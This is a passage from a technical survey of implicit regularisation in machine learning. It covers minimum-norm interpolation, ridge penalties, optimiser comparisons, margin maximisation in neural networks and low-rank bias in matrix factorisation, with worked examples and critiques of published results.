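With infinitely many features and fixed variances, benign overfitting occurs only under narrow conditions. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the variances $\lambda_k$ fall like $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, it occurs only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$, where they decay just fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Benign overfitting occurs much more easily in a large but finite space. Even if the main variances fall exponentially, adding a little equal variance in every direction is enough, provided the number of dimensions grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance is small compared with $n$ but not exponentially small.

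### Whether a ridge penalty still helps

Hastie and colleagues prove that, for uncorrelated features, the best ridge penalty is positive and beats the minimum-norm solution at every $\gamma$ and every noise level. The best value is $\lambda = d\sigma^2/r^2$. In the example above, it cuts the three errors of 2.59, 0.75 and 0.93 to about 0.43, 0.64 and 0.92, so the gain is large near $\gamma = 1$ and almost nothing at $\gamma = 10$. The tuned penalty also removes the peak of double descent, which comes from fitting noise with barely enough parameters. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example with a model trained on the others, finds the best penalty in large samples.

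The penalty helps here because the solution no longer fits the data exactly, so the gain is not evidence for the merit claim. Some norm penalties do preserve the exact fit. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* uses the unsquared length of the error vector as its loss, and a penalty below a critical strength then returns the minimum-norm interpolant. Any penalty moves the solution off an exact fit under the squared loss, which is flat nearby, but a weak penalty does not under the unsquared loss, which has a sharp corner there.

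Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, found that real data can behave differently from uncorrelated features. They predicted ten clinical measurements of 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 liver genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, ridge regression had a clear best penalty, and weaker penalties overfitted. With all 3,116 genes, five of the ten measurements had their lowest cross-validated error at the smallest penalty they tried, and for four others a vanishing penalty was close to the best.

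They explain this by the mechanism in the worked example. They prove that adding $q$ random features of variance $\lambda/q$ to a linear model and taking the minimum-norm solution becomes equivalent to ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ as $q$ grows. In real data, many weak directions can act like the random features. If they already shrink the solution too much, any further penalty makes predictions worse.

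Kobak and colleagues then asked whether the best penalty could be negative. They simulated 64 examples whose features all had a slight positive correlation and the same true weight, so the rule pointed along the strongest direction in the data. With 1,000 features, the best penalty was $-150$. The 999 weaker directions, each of variance 1, act on the strong one like a penalty of roughly 1,000, and the negative penalty removes part of that. The resulting weights are larger than the minimum-norm weights and predict better, which contradicts the penalty claim in this setting. They do not fit the training answers exactly, though, so the result does not contradict the merit claim.

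With uncorrelated features and the same signal-to-noise ratio, the best penalty at 1,000 features is $+100$. The two cases differ in how the rule aligns with the data. A positive penalty is always best when the rule has no preferred direction, but the best penalty can be zero or negative when the rule follows the strongest directions in the data. Hastie and colleagues also find that a zero penalty is best in their hidden-variable model when $\gamma$ is large.

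### An example against AdaGrad, and an answer to it

Comparing optimisers also tests the merit claim, since adaptive methods usually reach a different exact fit. Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem in which AdaGrad's fit fails completely. Each label is $+1$ or $-1$, and positives are more common. The first feature equals the label, and the second and third are always 1. Each example also has private features, which equal 1 and which no other example has. Positive examples have one and negative examples have five.

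AdaGrad started from zero converges to a multiple of the sign vector $\operatorname{sign}(X^\top y)$ if some multiple fits the data. Here the first three signs are positive, and each private feature takes the sign of its example's label. The sign vector gives $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$ on a positive example and $-1 + 2 - 5 = -4$ on a negative one, so a quarter of it fits every label. A new example's private features never appeared in training, so their weights are still zero. The prediction is $(1+2)/4 = 0.75$ for a new positive and $(-1+2)/4 = 0.25$ for a new negative, so AdaGrad's solution classifies both as positive.

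With seven positive and three negative training examples, gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution, which puts a weight of about 0.72 on the first feature and 0.11 on each of the two constant ones. It classifies new examples of both classes correctly, predicting 0.94 for a positive and $-0.49$ for a negative. Its norm is 0.85, against 1.25 for AdaGrad's solution, so the solution with the smaller norm predicts better here, which is consistent with the merit claim.

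Shah and colleagues altered the example to get the opposite result. Their only change was to shrink the labels and the first feature from $\pm 1$ to $\pm\ell$. On average, seven in every eight examples were positive. At $n = 10$ and $\ell = 1/32$, gradient descent reached 63% accuracy on new data, Adam 91% and a variant of AdaGrad 100%. The adaptive methods' advantage shrank as $\ell$ and $n$ grew. At $n = 100$ and $\ell = 1/8$, gradient descent also reached 100%, while Adam reached 90%.

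The result is weaker than it looks. Always answering "positive" would score about 87.5%, so Adam's 91% is only a small improvement. Shah and colleagues say gradient descent makes errors because it predicts only the positive class, and solving the equations for nine positives and one negative confirms that it would. But then it should also score about 87.5%, and the reported 63% is hard to explain. They predicted new labels from only the first three weights. In a related example where they used all the weights, no method was consistently best.

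The AdaGrad variant is also unusual in dividing each step by the square of the summed squared gradients instead of by the square root of that sum. Its first step is therefore proportional to $1/g^3$, where $g$ is the gradient for that weight, so the weights with the smallest gradients move furthest. Making $\ell$ small shrinks the gradient of the first feature, which happens to be the only informative one. With nine positives and one negative at $\ell = 1/32$, the first step moves that feature's weight about 17,000 times as far as the weight of each constant feature. The variant does well for much the same reason that rescaling the first feature would help.

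The variant's solution probably does not fit the training data either. With the stated step size, the first step puts the first weight near 50,000, so the training predictions are around $\pm 1{,}500$ for labels of $\pm 1/32$. The gradient is then so large that the rule reduces every later step to almost nothing. The reported distance from the minimum-norm solution, a median of about 47,000, is consistent with this. If so, the variant's solution does not interpolate the data, and its 100% is no evidence against the merit claim. Adam's solution is better evidence, but its advantage is small and uneven.

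*On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (Shah, Basu and colleagues, 2020) is a successor to the preprint. It keeps the table for $n = 10$ and $n = 50$ with the same numbers, but its formula for the variant has a sum of fourth powers in place of the squared sum. It adds a theory that sorts adaptive methods by whether their rescaled steps stay in the span of the training inputs. A version of AdaGrad that uses the full matrix of past gradients takes steps that stay in this span and reaches the minimum-norm solution, but the usual version, with one factor per weight, does not.

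The successor adds a regression test with 50 random features. AdaGrad had a lower test error than gradient descent with 10 examples (76.9 against 81.6) and a higher one with 40 (19.6 against 18.6), but the gaps are small and each figure averages only five runs. The paper also proves that all these methods converge to the same weights under any positive squared-norm penalty, so the choice of optimiser affects the final fit only when there is no penalty.

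### Choosing the norm to suit the problem

Both sides of that dispute take the Euclidean norm as the standard. Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, prove that every exact fit of a linear regression is the minimum-norm solution for some norm of the form $\sqrt{w^\top M w}$, where $M$ is a positive definite matrix. In the two-weight example, with the equation $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, their construction gives the fit $(5,0)$ the squared norm

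$$0.2\,w_1^2 + 0.8\,w_1w_2 + 25.8\,w_2^2.$$

Along the line of exact fits this equals $5 + 25w_2^2$, which is smallest at $(5,0)$. So the claim that the minimum-norm solution predicts well is empty if someone can choose the norm after seeing which solution predicts well.

Vaswani and colleagues also looked for a norm that improves on the Euclidean one. For regression without noise, they found none that lowers their error bound for every possible true rule, even when they knew exactly how the inputs vary. With noise, they could lower the bound, but the resulting solutions did not predict better in practice. For classification, a norm that accounts for the spread of the data gave a better bound and, on a small synthetic problem, a decision boundary closer to the ideal one.

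A minimum-norm solution can predict much better when the norm suits something known about the true rule. If only a few of the true weights are non-zero, the $\ell_1$ norm is suitable because it favours solutions with few non-zero weights. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* gives a new proof that, for uncorrelated Gaussian features and a sparse enough rule, the error of the minimum-$\ell_1$ solution is about $\sigma^2/\log(d/n)$. This is roughly $0.22\sigma^2$ with 100 features per example, where the minimum-Euclidean-norm solution loses 99% of the signal. The $\ell_1$ error goes to zero as $d/n$ grows, but slowly, and is still about $0.11\sigma^2$ at 10,000 features per example.

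Even this success depends on the Gaussian assumption. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, replace the Gaussian features with features that take only two values, $+s$ or $-s$. With enough features, every pattern of signs across the $n$ examples occurs as some feature. The smallest $\ell_1$ norm that fits the residuals from the strong features is then the largest absolute residual divided by $s$, whereas for Gaussian features it depends on the sum of squared residuals. With two-valued features, the worst example therefore determines the strong weight, instead of an average over all examples. For a suitable noise distribution, the error is at least $\sigma^2\log(n)/9$ with probability at least 1/5, and this lower bound grows with more data.

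The construction needs more than $2n\cdot 2^n$ features, about 42 million for 20 examples, so it is an extreme case. But Barzilai and Shamir fitted 75 noisy points of a cosine curve using 2,000 cosine features of decreasing size. The minimum-$\ell_1$ curve was clearly worse than the curves for the Euclidean norm and the max norm.

For the $\ell_p$ norms with $p > 1$, they prove that overfitting can be benign without Gaussian data. The condition involves $N$ weak features of variance $s^2$, and for the Euclidean norm it requires $n$ to be far above $s^2N$ and far below $N$, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) had already extended the effective-rank conditions to general norms, but only for Gaussian inputs.

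For the max norm, the lower limit on $n$ rises to $s^2N^2$. The case with 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak features meets the Euclidean condition easily, since $s^2N$ is 10, but misses the max-norm condition by a factor of 1,000, since $s^2N^2$ is a million. The max norm depends only on the largest weight, so the solution can fit the answers by putting a small weight on each of the 100,000 weak features, which barely raises the norm, and the strong weights stay far too small. Barzilai and Shamir note that Adam selects the minimum-max-norm solution in various regimes. On data like these, two optimisers that both fit every training answer could therefore differ greatly on new inputs, and the one that minimises the Euclidean norm would predict better.

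## From minimum norm to maximum margin in neural networks

Most of the linear results so far concern squared error, which a model can reduce to zero with finite weights. Classification networks usually train on a different loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow. Because the weights then have no final size, any claim about which solution training selects has to be about their direction.

### Why the weights never stop growing

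Suppose each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts a class by the sign of its output $f(x)$. Call $y f(x)$ the score of an example. It is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss adds up

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right)$$

over the training examples. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers, extends it to more than two classes.

The loss on an example falls as its score rises, but it never reaches zero. If a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$ classifies every training example correctly, doubling $w$ doubles every score and lowers the loss. No finite $w$ minimises the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing $\|w\|$. The predicted classes depend only on the direction $w/\|w\|$, which can converge while the norm grows.

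### The largest margin and the smallest norm

The margin of a linear classifier is its smallest score after dividing out the size of the weights,

$$\gamma(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i\, w^\top x_i}{\|w\|},$$

which is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example. Finding the direction with the largest margin is the same as solving

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

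If a direction classifies every training example correctly with margin $\gamma$, the shortest vector in that direction that meets the constraints has length $1/\gamma$, because its smallest score is exactly 1. A margin of 0.25 needs weights of length 4, and a margin of 0.5 needs length 2. The direction with the largest margin therefore contains the shortest vector that meets all the constraints. Each example only has to reach a score of 1, rather than match an exact output as in regression, so examples far from the boundary don't influence the solution.

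### Which direction gradient descent finds

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on a linear model finds this direction without any penalty. Their theorem requires data that some linear classifier separates perfectly, a small enough fixed step size, and a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. After $t$ steps the weights are

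$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the solution of the constrained problem above. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$, and for almost all data sets it stays bounded. The first term eventually dominates, so the direction of $w(t)$ converges to that of $\hat{w}$ from any starting point. Under squared error, by contrast, the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the training inputs still affects the final predictions.

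The exponential tail of the loss favours the examples closest to the boundary. Once the scores are large, an example with score $s$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to roughly $e^{-s}$, so an example with score 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with score 20. Late in training, each update is almost entirely a positive combination of the training inputs nearest the boundary, and $\hat{w}$ is also such a combination. Soudry and colleagues report that follow-up work found no convergence to the maximum margin for losses with heavier, polynomial tails.

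The choice of optimiser also matters. In small synthetic tests by Soudry and colleagues, momentum and SGD approached the same direction as gradient descent. When they multiplied one feature by 20 and trained with Adam for two million passes over the data, the model classified every example correctly but did not reach the maximum-margin direction.

### How slowly the direction converges

Consider two training points, $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$. The maximum-margin vector is $\hat{w} = (1,0)$. The second weight never changes, because the second feature is zero in both examples. Suppose it starts at 1 and the first weight starts at 0. With very small steps, and time $t$ measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, the first weight follows

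$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{w_1}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_1 + e^{w_1} = 1 + 2t,$$

and $w_1$ is soon close to $\log(2t)$. The angle between the weights and the best direction is $\arctan(1/w_1)$.

| Training time | First weight | Training loss | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 10 | $9\times10^{-5}$ | 5.7° |
| $2.4\times10^{8}$ | 20 | $4\times10^{-9}$ | 2.9° |
| $4\times10^{24}$ | 57 | $3\times10^{-25}$ | 1.0° |

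Halving the angle from 5.7° takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 5.7°. In general, Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss falls like $1/t$, while the gap between the current margin and the largest possible margin shrinks only like $1/\log t$.

Changes in direction can still alter predictions long after the training loss has become negligible. For the new input $(-0.06, 1)$, the model's output is $0.4$ at time 11,000 and $-0.2$ at time $2.4\times10^8$, so the predicted class switches. The later prediction is the maximum-margin one. Whether it is correct depends on the true effect of the second feature, and the training data contain no information about that effect.

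Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without a penalty. Between passes 400 and 4,000 over the data, the training error fell from 0.07% to zero, and the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 20.3 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory explains why the loss rose, since growing weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. A rising held-out loss alone is therefore a bad reason to stop training.

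The experiment is weak evidence that a larger margin helps. Most of the improvement, from 12.4% error at pass 50 to 9.1% at pass 400, came while training error was still falling. After that, error fell by 0.2 percentage points, in a single run. The theorem applies to neural networks only in special cases, such as when training adjusts a single layer and the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off.

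### Extending the theorem to networks

For a network with weights $\theta$, the argument about direction needs one extra property. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if

$$f(c\,\theta; x) = c^L f(\theta; x) \quad\text{for every } c > 0.$$

A ReLU network with $L$ layers has this property if it has no bias terms, which are constants added to the units' inputs. Scaling all the weights by $c$ then multiplies the output by $c^L$, one factor for each layer. This leaves every predicted class unchanged, and the natural margin is the smallest score divided by $\|\theta\|^L$. Weights in a direction with normalised margin $\gamma$ first meet the constraints $y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1$ when their norm reaches $\gamma^{-1/L}$, so maximising the margin is again equivalent to minimising $\|\theta\|$ under those constraints.

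Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied how this margin changes during training. The margin itself can dip briefly, so they tracked a smoothed version, which for the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$ summed over $N$ examples is

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L})}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The smoothed margin differs from the true margin by at most $\log N/\|\theta\|^L$, which shrinks as the weights grow. Lyu and Li proved that once the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is below 1, the smoothed margin never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. The margin has an upper limit, so there must be moments when the direction hardly changes as the norm grows. At these moments, the weights nearly satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum of the constrained problem.

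Lyu and Li's proof left open whether the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ converges, and they built a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks made of standard layers by showing that the path the direction traces has finite length.

Together, the two papers show that training converges in direction to a stationary point of the minimum-norm problem. Each premise of this result limits what it implies about real networks.

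Homogeneity excludes bias terms and skip connections. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output and appear in most large modern networks. Normalisation layers raise a separate problem, since rescaling the weights that feed them leaves the output unchanged. The result may still hold for networks the proof does not cover. Ji and Telgarsky found that the margins of all CIFAR training examples settled both in a network modified to be homogeneous and in a DenseNet, which has skip connections and biases.

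The theorem requires that training has classified every example correctly at some moment, but it does not cover how training reaches that point. This does not matter for a linear model, because every starting point leads to the same direction. A network, however, can have many stationary points, and its position at that moment can determine which one it approaches.

The result concerns the limit of infinite time. For ReLU networks it also assumes infinitesimally small steps, and Lyu and Li's proof for ordinary gradient descent covers only smoother networks. They show that the weight norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. If the norm were exactly proportional to this, it would grow by only about 8% between times 11,000 and $2.4\times10^8$ in a ten-layer network ($L=10$).

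Lyu and Li measured the effect on MNIST. After 10,000 passes at a constant learning rate, the normalised margin of a convolutional network was about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ and still rising slowly. They then raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which drove the training loss below $10^{-800}$ and the margin to about $1.2\times10^{-3}$. An ordinary training run therefore probably stops far from the largest margin it could reach. After the longer training, both training and test images also had to be altered more before their predicted class changed, so the network was more robust, though not necessarily more accurate on the test set.

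The remaining limit is that a stationary point, called a KKT point after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, need not be a minimum-norm solution. At a KKT point, the weights are a non-negative combination of the gradients of the scores that equal exactly 1. Every minimum-norm solution satisfies this condition, but other points can too, just as the slope of a curve is zero at its peaks as well as its troughs. The constrained problem is convex for linear models, so any KKT point is the minimum, but it usually isn't convex for networks.

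### Stationary points that are not minimum-norm

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, asked when the KKT point is really the minimum-norm solution. One of their counterexamples has only two training points, $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both with label $+1$, and a network with two ReLU units,

$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1^\top x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2^\top x).$$

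Suppose the first unit starts active on both points, with $v_1 > 0$, and the second starts active on neither. An inactive ReLU unit has zero gradient, so the second unit never changes and the first has to fit both points alone. As the first unit's weights grow, the second's become negligible in comparison. Training converges in direction to $w_1 = (0,2)$, $v_1 = 2$, with zeros for the second unit. The score of each point is $2\cdot2\cdot\tfrac14 = 1$, and the norm is $\sqrt8 \approx 2.83$.

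The norm falls to about 1.97 if each unit fits one point, with the first unit pointing along $(1,\tfrac14)$ and the second along $(-1,\tfrac14)$. The solution that training finds is not even a local minimum of the norm, because tilting the first unit slightly and switching on the second reduces it. If the second coordinate of both points is 0.01 instead of 0.25, the solution that training finds has about seven times the minimum norm. Vardi and colleagues show that this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

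Vardi and colleagues stress that the starting condition holds with constant probability under ordinary random initialisation, but that probability is only about 0.6% if the starting directions are uniformly random, counting both ways of assigning the two roles. A wider network is more likely to start with a unit for each point. But they also construct a network with four units, all with non-zero weights at the end, in which training again fails to reach even a local minimum. Most of their other counterexamples also start from specially chosen weights, and they do not estimate how often random initialisation leads to these failures.

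Their results depend heavily on the architecture. "Active" in this table means that every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example at the KKT point.

| Network | Linear units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | Global minimum | May not be a local minimum |
| Two layers, no shared weights, active | Global minimum | Local minimum, perhaps not global |
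| Two layers, shared weights, active | May not be a local minimum | May not be a local minimum |
| Three or more layers, no shared weights, active | May not be a local minimum | May not be a local minimum |

Fully connected linear networks of any depth always reach the global minimum. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across an image, and there is no such guarantee for networks with shared weights.

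Even when training reaches the minimum parameter norm, the architecture determines which norm of the effective weights is minimised. In a two-layer diagonal linear network, the effective weight on feature $i$ is a product $\beta_i = a_i b_i$. For a given $\beta_i$, $a_i^2 + b_i^2$ is smallest when the factors are equal in size, where it equals $2|\beta_i|$. Minimising the Euclidean norm of the parameters therefore minimises the $\ell_1$ norm of the effective weights. In a fully connected linear network, it minimises their Euclidean norm instead. So the same bias towards small parameters can lead to different classifiers on the same data. In matrix factorisation, discussed in the next section, training can even lower the rank of a matrix while every norm grows.

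### Tests against a known minimum-norm network

Checking directly whether training finds the minimum-norm network requires knowing what that network is, which for non-linear networks is possible only in special cases. Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023) used two such cases in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on squared error, and their norm excludes the bias terms.

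With a single input number, half the sum of squared weights a network needs to represent a curve equals the total change in the curve's slope, provided the slope is zero somewhere. Park and colleagues took points from $y = |x|$ with $x$ between 1 and 2 and between $-2$ and $-1$. The slope must rise from $-1$ to $+1$, a change of 2, and every convex curve that follows the data on both sides has this total change. The V-shaped $|x|$ and the flat-bottomed $\max(|x|, 1)$ are therefore both minimum-norm fits, but at $x=0$ the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. Because their norms are equal, the claim that minimum-norm solutions generalise better gives no reason to prefer either one.

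Park and colleagues trained networks with 200 units on 30 such points, using gradient descent with and without momentum, Adam, and a method that also estimates curvature. The scale of the starting weights mattered far more than the optimiser. With small starting weights and no weight decay, all four methods found a nearly convex curve close to $|x|$. With starting weights ten times larger, the curves were often not convex, so their norms were larger than necessary. Weight decay moved these curves towards a minimum-norm shape, but raised the final training loss from about zero to $2\times10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ at the two strengths tested.

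Their other test used inputs with 3, 15 or 31 features. The network had to output 1 at the origin and 0 everywhere outside a ball of radius 1, and the authors compared the result with the known minimum-norm function that is the same in every direction. Averaged over directions, the trained networks had nearly the same profile as this function, but only after the authors stretched the theoretical profile by a factor chosen for a good fit, about 3.5 with 31 features. They justify the stretching by showing that the profile is practically zero well inside the ball, so a stretched version has a smaller norm and still fits almost exactly. The trained networks also dipped below zero, which the theoretical function does not.

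In 31 dimensions, Adam found the same profile as the other optimisers, but its sum of squared weights was about ten times as large. A network can therefore compute something close to the minimum-norm function with weights that are far from minimum-norm. Measuring only the weights would have suggested that Adam had no bias towards that function.

These experiments measure how closely a network matches a known function, not its test error on natural data. They also use networks with a single hidden layer, the only kind for which Park and colleagues knew the minimum-norm solution.

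### One or two ReLU units in high dimensions

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, replace such experiments with a proof for very small networks on random data. The networks have either one unit, which can fit only positive answers, or two units, one positive and one negative. Training minimises squared error by adjusting the weights into each unit. The number of features must be at least of order $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples, which makes the training inputs nearly perpendicular to each other.

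In this setting, the positive unit learns to fit the examples with positive answers and soon outputs zero on the rest, while the negative unit does the opposite. Each unit then behaves like linear regression on its own examples. The result is not exactly the minimum-norm solution, because in the first step all the examples are still active. The examples with the wrong sign push the weights away from themselves and then switch off, so nothing later removes that push. The distance between the trained weights of a unit and the minimum-norm ones is of the order of

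$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\text{total variance of the features}}}.$$

Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close but not identical. The distance between them shrinks as the number of features grows, but the weights shrink too. With nearly perpendicular inputs, the squared length of the minimum-norm solution is about the sum of the squared answers it fits, divided by the same total variance. For 100 examples, half with answer $+1$ and half with $-1$, and a million features of variance 1, each unit's minimum-norm weights have a length of about 0.007, and the formula gives a distance of 0.01 before constants. Depending on the constants, the gap may be a small fraction of the weights' length, but that fraction does not vanish as the number of features grows. When all the answers are positive, the single unit reaches the minimum-norm solution exactly.

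The result also requires starting weights that give every training example a small positive output in every unit. With a single unit and random starting weights, some positive examples begin inactive, and in simulations they stayed that way, so the unit never fitted them. The same mechanism appears in Vardi and colleagues' two-unit example. Lai and colleagues contrast their result with earlier proofs for two extreme cases. With exactly perpendicular inputs, training from small weights reaches the minimum-norm solution. For worst-case data and one unit, the only guarantee is that the trained weights lie at most twice as far from the starting weights as the nearest exact fit does.

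### When minimum-norm deep networks are stable

Even if training selects the minimum-norm network, that network might predict badly. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) use stability to address this problem in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*. A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the prediction on a new input. Stable methods have small generalisation gaps, because a model that depends little on any one example cannot do much better on its training examples than on new ones.

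El Harzli and colleagues assume that some procedure returns the minimum-norm exact fit, and prove that this fit is stable under three conditions. First, some network must fit the data with the norm of every weight matrix at most $B$, however many examples there are. Second, the minimum-norm network must contain a layer $k$ whose weight matrix is nearly rank one, so it passes on little more than a single number computed from its input. Third, that number, which the earlier layers produce, must itself be stable.

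The layers after $k$ can do little except multiply that number by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. The number cannot be tiny on any training example, because the later layers would then need larger weights than a minimum-norm network can have to turn it into a label of $+1$ or $-1$. Replacing one training example hardly changes the number, and the networks trained before and after the replacement must both scale it to the same labels on the remaining examples, so their outputs nearly agree.

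The conditions differ in how realistic they are:

- A fixed limit $B$ is plausible when a reasonably simple rule generates the labels without noise. It is implausible for random labels, which generally need larger weights as the data grow.
- Theorists have proved that a nearly rank-one layer exists only in extremely deep networks. With $B = 2$, data that a three-layer network can fit, and a tolerance of 1%, the formula in the paper requires about 209 layers. Experiments find such layers at ordinary depths, so this condition may hold much more widely than the proof.
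- El Harzli and colleagues do not prove that the early layers are stable, and they call it an open question. This is the most serious gap, because it assumes for part of the network much of what the theorem concludes for the whole.

The bound is also loose. If the layer has exactly rank one and the single number changes by $\epsilon$, the final output changes by at most $(1 + 8B^{2L-k+1})\,\epsilon$. For an eight-layer network with $B = 2$ and $k = 7$, this is $8{,}193\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$ with 50,000 examples, the limit is about 37, which is useless for outputs that should be near $+1$ or $-1$.

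El Harzli and colleagues also show that minimum norm is not enough to ensure stability without the low-rank layer. Their counterexample is a three-layer network trained on two points, $(\tfrac12, 0)$ with label $+1$ and $(0, \tfrac1{10})$ with label $-1$. Replacing the first point with $(\tfrac14, 0)$ raises the minimum-norm network's output at $(\tfrac12, 0)$ from 1 to 2, although the number they track in the early layers does not change. The predicted class is still correct, so in this case the instability matters for regression but not for classification.

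The paper also treats gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, as a way to find minimum-norm exact fits, citing theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Those theorems guarantee only a KKT point, and they require each score to be at least 1, whereas El Harzli and colleagues require the output to equal the label. Their theorem therefore applies to networks trained by gradient descent only if training reaches the true minimum, and Vardi and colleagues give examples where it does not.

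## Matrix factorisation, where training can lower rank while every norm grows

In the linear networks of the last section, the architecture determined which norm of the effective weights training reduced. Theorists have used matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, to test whether some norm, perhaps an unfamiliar one, always describes the solution training finds. In some completion problems, training makes every norm of the solution grow without limit while its rank approaches the lowest possible value.

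### Filling in a table with a linear network

Suppose a matrix $W$ holds the ratings that viewers (rows) give to films (columns), but only some ratings are known. The known entries are the training examples, and the error on the missing ones is the test error. Infinitely many matrices fit the known entries, so people usually assume that the true matrix has low rank, meaning few linearly independent rows. In a rank-1 matrix, all viewers have the same tastes up to a scale factor.

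The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs along perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The nuclear norm, $\|W\|_*$, is the sum of the singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the Euclidean length of the matrix's entries written as a vector.

We can complete the matrix by writing $W = UV^\top$ and running gradient descent on $U$ and $V$. This is a linear network with one hidden layer. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the factorisation puts no limit on the rank of $W$.

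The smallest weights that can produce a given $W$ satisfy

$$\min_{UV^\top = W}\ \tfrac12\left(\|U\|^2 + \|V\|^2\right) = \|W\|_*.$$

When $U$ and $V$ are single numbers, this is the rule that gave the diagonal network its $\ell_1$ norm. For matrices, the split with the smallest norm gives each factor the square root of every singular value. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, credit this identity to Srebro and colleagues in 2004. The minimum-norm solution of the two-layer network is therefore the exact fit whose product has the smallest nuclear norm.

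### Two opposing conjectures

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, 2017) conjectured that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm without any penalty, if the steps are small enough and the weights start close enough to zero. This is the selection claim for a two-layer linear network. In one experiment, they tried to reconstruct a 50 by 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random weighted sums of its entries. Gradient descent on full-size factors, started near zero, reconstructed the matrix well, and the nuclear norm of the result was close to the smallest possible.

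They proved the conjecture for measurements that commute. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, so its weights also form a matrix. The measurements commute if any two of these weight matrices give the same product in either order. When each measurement is a single known entry, two entries in the same row usually break this condition.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, doubted that any norm could explain which solution gradient descent finds. They trained products of two, three and four factors to complete random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When many entries were known, the solutions at every depth came close to the smallest nuclear norm. When few were known, none did, and gradient descent instead found matrices of lower effective rank, especially with three or more factors. These matrices also predicted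 the missing entries better than the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. At depth two, this contradicts the claim that the minimum-norm solution generalises best, because the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one produced by the network with the smallest weights.

Arora and colleagues attribute the preference for low rank to how singular values grow. With $N$ factors and a suitable start, each singular value $\sigma$ changes at a rate proportional to $\sigma^{2-2/N}$ times how steeply the loss falls in that direction, so large singular values grow faster than small ones. Suppose two singular values start at 0.001 and the loss falls twice as steeply in the first direction as in the second throughout training. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached about 0.5 if training adjusts $W$ directly, 0.03 with two factors and 0.006 with three. If the first direction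 is enough to fit the data, training can fit them before the second singular value has grown much. Starting closer to zero widens the gap.

### A two-by-two example

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem in which low rank and low norm conflict completely. Three entries of a 2 by 2 matrix are known, and the top-left entry $a$ is missing:

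$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $-1$ for every $a$, so the two singular values always multiply to 1, and one can shrink only if the other grows. The last column gives the effective rank, a continuous version of rank that equals 2 when the two singular values are equal and approaches 1 as one becomes much larger than the other.

| $a$ | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm | Effective rank |
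|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 10.10 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 100.01 | 1.001 |

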